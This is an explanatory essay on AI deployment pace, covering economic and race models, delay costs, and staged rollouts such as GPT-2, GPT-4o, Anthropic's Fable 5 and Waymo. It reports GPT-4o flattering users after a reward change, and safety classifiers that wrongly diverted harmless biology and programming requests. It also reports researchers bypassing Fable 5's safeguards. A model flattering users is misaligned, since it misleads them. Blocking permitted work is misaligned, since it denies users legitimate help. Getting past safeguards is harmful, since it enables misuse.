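For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm wherever it arises. Examples include early warning systems, rules for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers and better AI tools for people who defend computer networks. They prefer this to nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI, because one leak or a cheaper training method can defeat such limits.

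The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, from May 2026, applies the argument from slow adoption to effects on the labor market but not to deliberate misuse, because attackers, unlike factories, don't have to reorganize before they can use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems may help in the short run. However, they estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only months, so defenders must use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids. Governments have done little of this work, they admit, and a country that neglects it while also rejecting restraint has neither defense.

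AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that progress has strict speed limits. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan himself defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Slow adoption is likely to hold AI companies back least, because they can use a new model for their own research without waiting for customers to change. METR estimates that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent speedup, which suggests that this is already happening, though a doubling in pace is not necessarily a discontinuity.

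### Two economic models of the best pace

Economists have tried to calculate how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With some probability, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. Sectors using it then suffer damage in proportion to its power, and some of them cannot switch back.

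As long as no disaster occurs, society lowers its estimate of the probability μ that one is coming. The estimate falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one is coming. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%. Adoption should therefore begin in the sectors where damage would be smallest, go slowly at first and speed up later.

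The example assumes that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption here because the possible damage grows with the technology's power, while more of its benefits lie in the distant future, where a short delay hardly affects them. When the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement justifies faster adoption instead.

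Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different result with a simpler model. A regulator decides what share of possible AI use to allow in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, also damage d. The probability that AI is harmful is μ. Because d is larger than b, a regulator who knew of the harm would allow no use. If AI is harmful, the probability of finding out before the second period equals the share of use allowed in the first.

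If the regulator can reverse adoption, immediate full release has an expected value of b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b, where b is the benefit in each period, d is the damage if AI is harmful, μ is the probability that it is harmful, and δ is the weight given to the second period. The expected result of the trial is b − μd. The remaining term is the expected later benefit, which counts only the case where AI proves harmless because the regulator otherwise withdraws it. Full release is worthwhile when μ is below (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb). (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its expression for the expected value implies a plus sign.) With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, that limit is about 39%, compared with 25% for a regulator who expects to learn nothing.

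The table below shows the best share of use to allow in the first period, given Gans's assumptions and these illustrative numbers. The laboratory learning column assumes that researchers have a 50% chance of detecting an existing harm before the second period, however much people use AI.

| Probability of harm | Reversible? | No learning | Laboratory learning | Learning from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
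| 20% | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 26% | Yes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | No | 100% | 0% | 69% |
| 26% | No | 0% | 0% | 47% |

The two papers make different assumptions about whether learning about a technology requires using it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same rate even if nobody adopts the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption, though they concede that early adoption might help people learn or might add to the risk. Gans replies that laboratories can find direct effects but may miss how people adjust. In schools, for example, generative AI might first discourage students by making assessment harder, and later help them through personalized teaching.

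Irreversibility is a reason for caution in both models, but in Gans's model it is not always a reason to wait. As the last row of the table shows, a regulator who would otherwise reject AI may allow some use to learn from it. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, therefore recommends small experiments instead of a pause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator choose between releasing a system immediately and running a limited trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. A trial helps only if the harm appears at the scale of the trial, and Gans notes that a social media algorithm can seem harmless at first and change behavior more broadly once deployed.

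### What use does not reveal

Supporters of slowing deployment reply that use mainly reveals faults that users can see and want to report. OpenAI's goblins, for example, lasted through several generations of models. Users also have little reason to report harm to someone else. A landlord may be happy with a system that screens tenants unfairly, and the rejected tenants may never learn that it exists.

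Using a system can also change the people whose reactions are meant to guide its revision. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on psychology and economics to argue that people form many of their preferences through interaction. For example, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. Preferences about a new technology are often both weak and uncertain. If a companion chatbot gradually makes its users want less human company, their satisfaction with it may rise as the harm grows.

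In its 2023 statement, OpenAI presented a similar process as a benefit, because society and AI could "co-evolve" while people worked out what they wanted. Both descriptions can be accurate, and developers could learn which fits a given product by withholding it from a randomly chosen group for several months and comparing that group with users. This experiment would require a small delay.

A small change to Gans's model shows that the value of early release depends heavily on whether harm is visible. In this version, full use reveals an existing harm only with probability s, the probability of harm is 30%, and the other numbers are as before. If adoption is reversible, full release is worth −0.38 + 0.81s, so its value is positive only when s is above about 47%. If adoption is irreversible, the best choice is to allow no use in the first period, even when use is certain to reveal the harm.

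The two sides therefore disagree about whether a given harm becomes apparent early and whether people can undo it. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery early and could undo it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. A gradual change in what users want could be both hard to notice and hard to reverse.

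## The case that slowing down rewards those who do not

A developer that waits delays only its own systems. Several companies and at least two countries are building similar ones and can carry on. Critics of slowdowns therefore argue that waiting does little to postpone advanced AI and mostly changes who builds it. If the developers who take the most care over revising objectives are also the ones who wait, less careful developers will build the most powerful systems.

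This objection combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- A careful developer that slows down loses influence over how people build AI, because researchers, investors and lawmakers pay most attention to the leaders.
- A less careful developer takes the lead.
- Delay costs lives and income, because people wait longer for whatever good the technology would do.

Slowing down can reduce a company's influence, change which company leads, and harm people by delaying AI, but one of these effects can occur without the others. If the company in third place withdraws, it loses influence but the leader stays the same. If the world had only one AI developer, that developer would have no competitor to fall behind, but a delay would still harm the public.

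### Careful and careless developers

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compared AI developers to racers crossing a minefield in which any one mine could endanger them all. A developer that moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, and one that moves too slowly may let a more reckless one get ahead. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, hoped that cautious developers would together always have enough power to stop incautious ones from deploying dangerous systems, or to stop those systems from causing a catastrophe.

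Containment may require capable AI. Cautious developers could use their systems to patch security holes, watch for dangerous projects and speed up safety research, but only if they had kept building such systems. Karnofsky expected a nerve-wracking situation even if safety added just 10% to the work of building a powerful system, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

He also saw that the argument could mislead the people it was meant to guide, because developers can easily persuade themselves that their own systems are safer than everyone else's and that they should go ahead. If they all do so, they will all hurry and cite caution as the reason.

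Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, where his wife is a co-founder and president, so he has a large financial stake in its success. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that too many players in AI either don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He therefore rejected the common view that everyone in AI would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. He predicted that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would celebrate and find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly. He would welcome slower progress in itself, but thought that pursuing it this way would do more harm than good.

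Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that on September 12, 2026, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call for pacing within nine hours of its publication. Endorsing an essay requires almost no sacrifice, so this doesn't show that any of them would accept a real loss. But it is now somewhat harder to assume that the leading companies would refuse a joint slowdown.

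### How a race affects safety

Competition can also make every developer less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

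A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures enmity, from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is ε × se ÷ μ. Its expected loss is ε ÷ n, because it wins one race in n and its own safety level matters only when it wins. The gain and loss are equal when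 s = μ ÷ (en). If μ ÷ (en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

The table below uses the paper's formulas to show the probability of disaster in races with μ = 2 when teams know nobody's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's.

| Teams | Enmity | Know none | Know own | Know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
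| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the risk rises with more teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but a close second forces it to reduce safety. The winner's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves only a 20% chance that the AI succeeds.

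There are exceptions. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because a weak and desperate team is less likely to win. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. When both skill and enmity matter little, making all capabilities public can also be safer than letting each team know only its own.

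The model gives a careful company some reason not to join the race for the sake of influence. With μ = 2, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a fifth team raises the risk from 50% to 60%. But all the teams in the model have the same attitude to safety, so the model can't show what happens when a careful team leaves and careless ones remain, the case that worried Karnofsky.

The result on knowledge also suggests a drawback to outside evaluation, since a public report on how fast one company is improving informs its rivals too. But the model leaves out agreements, and companies that agree to slow down need to know whether the others are complying. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements require.

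### A game with two players

A smaller game shows when two developers could slow down together. Developers A and B each choose to slow or to rush, and each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B slows | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B slows, developer A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by slowing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by slowing. Rushing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had slowed. This prisoner's dilemma captures the competitive objection well, because a developer that slows alone gets 0.

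Now suppose that a developer rushing alone has a 50% chance of causing an accident that leaves both with nothing. Its expected payoff falls from 4 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same. If B slows, A now does better by slowing too, getting 3 instead of 2. Mutual slowing is now stable, but so is mutual rushing, because a developer that expects its rival to rush still gets 1 by rushing and 0 by slowing.

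The outcome depends on how much each trusts the other to slow. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 3p to A and rushing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should slow only if p is above one half. Inspections and public commitments could help by raising p, even if they did not make the systems safer.

Fear of an accident changes behavior only if the developers share it. Rushing alone becomes worse than mutual slowing once the chance of an accident exceeds 25%, since 4 × 0.75 = 3. A developer that puts the chance at 10% expects 3.6 from rushing alone, more than the 3 from mutual slowing, so it will rush. A rival that puts the chance at 50% wants both to slow down, but if it knows the first developer will rush, it will rush too, to get 1 instead of 0.

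Safety research can encourage developers to rush in this game. If a new technique cuts the chance of an accident from 50% to 20%, rushing alone is worth 3.2, and both developers go back to rushing. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger.

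### Sacks's challenge to the companies

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, has long argued that the US must not hesitate. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reported his warning in January. When Amodei's essay appeared in September, Sacks and other prominent technology figures replied that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, according to Berkowitz.

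Late that night, he also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call for pacing was either an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favor the companies.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI they were the frontier, so the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He objected to waiving antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to an approval process that would replace product liability, under which companies pay for harm their defective products cause. He also questioned METR's independence.

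Sacks had a fair point against any company that will show restraint only in return for legal favors. If Anthropic believes that another month of testing would prevent a disaster, it can take the month without a waiver. But his dare is a poor test of sincerity, because in the game above, a developer that would much prefer mutual slowing still has good reason not to slow alone. The dare also conflicts with his warning about adversaries, who would gain as much from a voluntary slowdown as from a compulsory one.

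Product liability could make rushing less attractive by making companies pay for the accidents they cause. Constantin reports that Europe is extending strict product liability to standalone software from December 9, 2026, so that an injured person does not have to prove negligence. Liability should work best for harms that a court can trace and a company can afford to pay for. It adds little in the case that worries Amodei most, where the damage might exceed what any company could pay.

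### What a delay costs in lives and income

Even without rivals, people would have reasons not to wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) estimates how long a delay would be worthwhile for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

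In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, their risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, life expectancy rises as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

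Bostrom then assumed that safety research reduces the risk over time. Waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die each year. The table gives some of his optimal delays. Annual safety progress is the share of the remaining risk that a year of work removes.

| Annual safety progress | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
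| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

His formula implies that, when the risk is 20%, waiting a little longer is worthwhile only if the risk is falling by at least about two percentage points a year. Long delays make sense when the initial risk is high and research reduces it steadily but not quickly. If research barely reduces the risk, waiting usually just means more people die.

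This argument still leaves room for some slowdowns. Bostrom expected safety research to go fastest just after developers first have the dangerous system, because they can then study it and use it to help with the work. He therefore favored moving quickly until that point and then often pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Using the new system for research during a pause still involves deploying it internally, with the dangers that brings.

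The calculation includes only people alive today. Bostrom noted that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. The calculation also treats a given chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing that percentage of people for certain. By this measure, killing 96% of humanity would be worthwhile if the other 4% then lived for 1,400 years, since average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Most people would reject that trade, which suggests that average life expectancy is the wrong guide to risks this large.

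Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, described Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerationism, a position he called abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*. Bostrom wrote that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy.

The number of deaths a delay causes also depends on how long it postpones cures, so it would be a mistake to multiply 170,000 deaths a day by the length of any proposed delay. For a 14-day waiting period, that gives about 2.4 million deaths, which is right only if the wait postpones cures for nearly everything by 14 days. Most AI releases don't lead to such cures. New medicines also need long clinical trials, as Bostrom pointed out, and where promising drugs are already waiting for trials, releasing a model slightly later may cause few additional deaths.

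The income lost to a delay depends on whether AI raises the growth rate permanently or raises income only once. If AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 4%, a one-year delay leaves income about 2% lower in every later year. If AI instead gives income a single lasting boost, the delay loses one year of that boost and nothing afterwards. Bostrom cites a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones in which the acceptable risk depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also helps people live longer.

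### How much a careful developer has to give up

A leader can slow down and stay in first place if it uses only part of its lead, meaning the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. With a six-month lead, it could spend four months on testing and still finish first. Alternatively, it could move at 80% of the follower's speed and stay ahead for 30 months, or at half the follower's speed and stay ahead for 12. If the follower advances partly by copying the leader, slowing the leader will also slow the follower, and the lead will last longer.

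Bostrom considered this one of the more attractive kinds of pause because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thought it was unclear who was ahead in 2026, and estimated any lead at a few months. Amodei accepts a similar limit for countries. According to Berkowitz, he wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian states, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

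However, a lead can shrink for reasons other than restraint. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus agreed that China was closing the gap with the US but denied that too much regulation was the cause.

Some safety measures are so small a burden that competition hardly discourages developers from adopting them. In his 2025 interview, Karnofsky argued that companies can get large safety benefits for a very small "safety tax", and that rivals are more likely to copy measures when that tax is small. If a developer that slows alone gets 1.5 instead of 0 in the two-player game with accident risk included, each developer gets a higher payoff by slowing whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other. Requiring a person to approve a few dangerous actions might be a small enough burden for this to hold, but a long halt to using AI for research probably would not be.

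The dispute therefore depends on how much ground each proposed slowdown would give up to rivals, how long the leader's lead is, whether rivals fear an accident enough to slow as well, and how quickly waiting reduces the risk. The last may be the hardest to measure. In Bostrom's table, if the initial risk is 50%, the best delay is more than nine years when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and zero when it removes 1%. Nobody has yet shown which rate is closer to the truth.

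## Staged rollouts: what a limited release finds and costs

A developer that fears losing ground to rivals can still limit the damage from a faulty system by releasing it in stages and going back a stage if something goes wrong. The developer learns from real use, which supporters of early release value, and a fault reaches fewer people while staff track it down.

### The procedure

A typical staged rollout has four steps, starting with the developer's own staff and ending with the general public. The table shows how these steps might work for a chatbot. The conditions for moving forward and back are invented.

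| Step | Who uses the system | Widen if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Two weeks pass without an unexplained serious fault | The system acts outside its permitted limits |
| Selected testers | Outside experts and a few customers | 1,000 hours of attempts fail to defeat the safeguards | Someone defeats them in a way that would help an attacker |
| Small share of traffic | 1% of users, chosen at random | Complaints stay at the old version's level for two weeks | Staff confirm one serious fault |
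| General release | Everyone | – | Serious faults exceed a fixed limit |

Staff should write down the conditions for expanding a release before each step begins. Otherwise, people who are keen to launch can treat almost any mixed result as good enough. The company must also be able to reverse a step. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can keep the old version ready and switch users back within a day or so, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

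Internal use carries risks for outsiders too, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### How much use it takes to reveal a fault

Suppose a fault occurs at random in 1 of every 100,000 sessions. The chance that n sessions all avoid it is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−n/100,000). That chance falls to 5% at about 300,000 sessions, so a limited release needs about that many to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of sessions needed is about 3 divided by the fault's probability.

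The next table applies the rule to a product with 100 million sessions a day. For the last column, we assume staff need two days to diagnose and remove the fault.

| Share of sessions | Time to a 95% chance of one fault | Faulty sessions a day | Faulty sessions during the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 days | 1 | 2 |
| 1% | 7 hours | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 43 minutes | 100 | 200 |
| 100% | 4 minutes | 1,000 | 2,000 |

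On average, about three sessions have gone wrong by the time the fault has a 95% chance of having appeared, whatever the size of the release. A small release therefore takes as much harm to reveal a fault as a large one, but less harm follows while people work on the repair. The developer waits seven hours for the evidence instead of four minutes, which is a very small drawback.

A limited release takes much longer to reveal a fault that people often fail to recognize. If users report only 1 faulty session in 100, the developer needs 30 million sessions for a 95% chance of getting even one report, which takes 30 days at 1% exposure. A fault is even harder to find if the complaints it causes resemble ordinary ones. Suppose users already complain about 1 session in 1,000, and the fault adds 1 in 100,000. To have a 95% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, the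 developer would need about 130 million sessions with the new version, even with all other users as a comparison group. At 1% exposure, that would take more than four months.

The calculation also assumes that faults occur at random. If a fault appears only in Tamil and the trial includes no Tamil speakers, the trial will miss it however long it runs.

A harm that builds up slowly takes time to detect, however many sessions the developer runs. If a chatbot makes people lonelier after six weeks of daily use, a million people can try it for seven hours and show no sign of harm. The developer has to follow the same people for at least six weeks and compare them with people who kept the old version. If users enjoy whatever is harming them, a larger trial only makes the developer more confident in the harmful version.

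### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI carried out the best-known early staged release of a language model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs from a short prompt, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released progressively larger versions that year, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

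In the meantime, researchers at Cornell University asked readers to rate the credibility of text generated by different versions of GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's output, and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November.

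Each size of GPT-2 gave a fair idea of what the next would do, which people need in order to learn from a staged release. But OpenAI could not withdraw a model after publishing it, because anyone could keep a copy. It also had less control over the timing than it seemed to. In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the largest version, two graduate students published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

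### GPT-4o, April 2025

The GPT-4o update that flattered users was released after automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the data from the buttons probably increased it further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

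Ratings from the same buttons were then part of the trial's evaluation of the update. Training had pushed the model toward answers that earn a thumbs-up, so good ratings in the trial were weak evidence that the new reward had left nothing out. Detecting an omission would have required a measure that training had not used.

No test in OpenAI's release process measured flattery, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI released it because the numbers were good.

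The full rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed its system prompt, the instructions it receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. People therefore had the faulty update for four or five days.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the company had limited the update to 1% of them over the same days, only roughly 5 million people would have used it. But staff might have taken longer to notice the sycophancy, because the public outcry came from a very large audience.

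OpenAI then revised its launch rules as well as the model. It decided that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality should block a launch even when the user trials look good. It also began adding tests for flattery to the release process, and planned to let volunteers try some models and comment before launch. These changes deal better with faults that experts can sense within an hour than with faults that take months to develop. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The new rules don't require the longer trial that would address this.

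### Mythos Preview, Glasswing and Fable 5, 2026

By contrast, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a risk it had already identified. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic hoped that limiting access would give defenders time to repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

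| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview goes to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends the program to about 150 more organizations |
| June 9 | The public gets Claude Fable 5, and the partners get Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after a US government order |
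| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public with a stricter filter |
| August 7 | Anthropic relaxes Fable 5's limits on biology |

The early work found flaws much faster than people could fix them. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Volunteers who maintain free software had more trouble, and had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said that the usual 90-day period for repairs was still running and that it had probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

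The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details outsiders would need to check its figures. The published counts are also of faults in other people's software. Anthropic's progress reports give no similar count of faults that partners found in the model itself, so they provide little evidence of how well a restricted release reveals that a model's objective is incomplete.

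Anthropic had said it would widen access only once its safeguards were strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. On June 2, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet built such safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later, it judged its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and launched Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed its position.

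Anthropic had evidence to support the decision. It had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks, and they had found none in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test. But Anthropic itself wrote the condition, ran much of the testing and decided when it had been met. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that an Anthropic executive attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards, and that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier. If Anthropic had set a numerical condition in April, it would have been easier to tell whether commercial pressure played a part.

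Nobody had agreed on what would justify reversing the release. The US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. On June 12 it barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new frontier releases. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, but if the claim is true, withdrawing Fable 5 protected few people.

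After the dispute, Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The rating depends on how much ability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A regulator could attach a required response to each level, so that the regulator and the companies would know in advance when a model has to be withdrawn.

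A developer can also widen access by topic, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model. At first they diverted almost every biology question, including harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the classifier cut these diversions by about 85% in tests. Holding back the whole model until the classifier was ready would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months. The stricter filter that followed the government's order, however, narrowed access. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stopped more ordinary programming requests.

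The restriction gave defenders only a limited head start. Crosley writes in *Project Glasswing* that by September, about five months after the restricted launch, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting known flaws, with 50 successes against 56. In early June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and GLM-5.3 came close on this test in about three.

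### Waymo and Cruise in California

Driverless cars provide a longer record because California requires companies to get approval for each stage of a rollout. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission must also approve passenger services. In 2023 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, controlled by General Motors (GM), carried passengers around San Francisco without drivers.

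After an incident between a Cruise car and a fire truck on an emergency call, the DMV first asked the company to halve its fleet, InsideEVs reported. Then, on October 2, a Cruise car ran over and dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, but let it continue testing with safety drivers.

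The main grounds in the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision. A staged rollout stops working if the developer conceals what happened at the current stage, because the regulator has no other basis for deciding on the next one. A staged AI release has the same weakness when the company reports its own test results.

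Cruise never recovered its position. In December 2024, GM said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand (Mathews, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* put Cruise's operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion, on revenue of less than $500 million. It put GM's own investment at $2.4 billion, but Shepardson and Eckert's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* put it at more than $10 billion. GM had once hoped for $50 billion in revenue from Cruise by 2030, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*.

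The suspension can't explain all of this, because Cruise was losing money long before it and was resuming operations when GM withdrew. Still, the company lost more than a year while Waymo kept expanding.

Waymo continued to open its service in steps. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported on September 2 that Waymo was gradually admitting people who had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. By October 14, it had opened San Diego and Tampa to everyone, so the limited stage there lasted about six weeks. Waymo still grew during these staged releases. Its paid rides doubled between April 2025 and March 2026, to 500,000 a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. By late October, the service covered 15 US cities.

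The company has also reversed part of its rollout when necessary. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, describes how Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, then restored them gradually from the end of July. Weekly rides in California peaked at about 330,000 in April, averaged 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August, then reached 357,000 in September. If the pause caused the whole drop from April's peak, Waymo lost around 440,000 rides over the summer, though seasonal changes in demand may explain some of that. Withdrawing freeways reduced Waymo's weekly rides in the state by about 13% at worst, whereas Cruise's driverless service ended altogether when it lost its permits.

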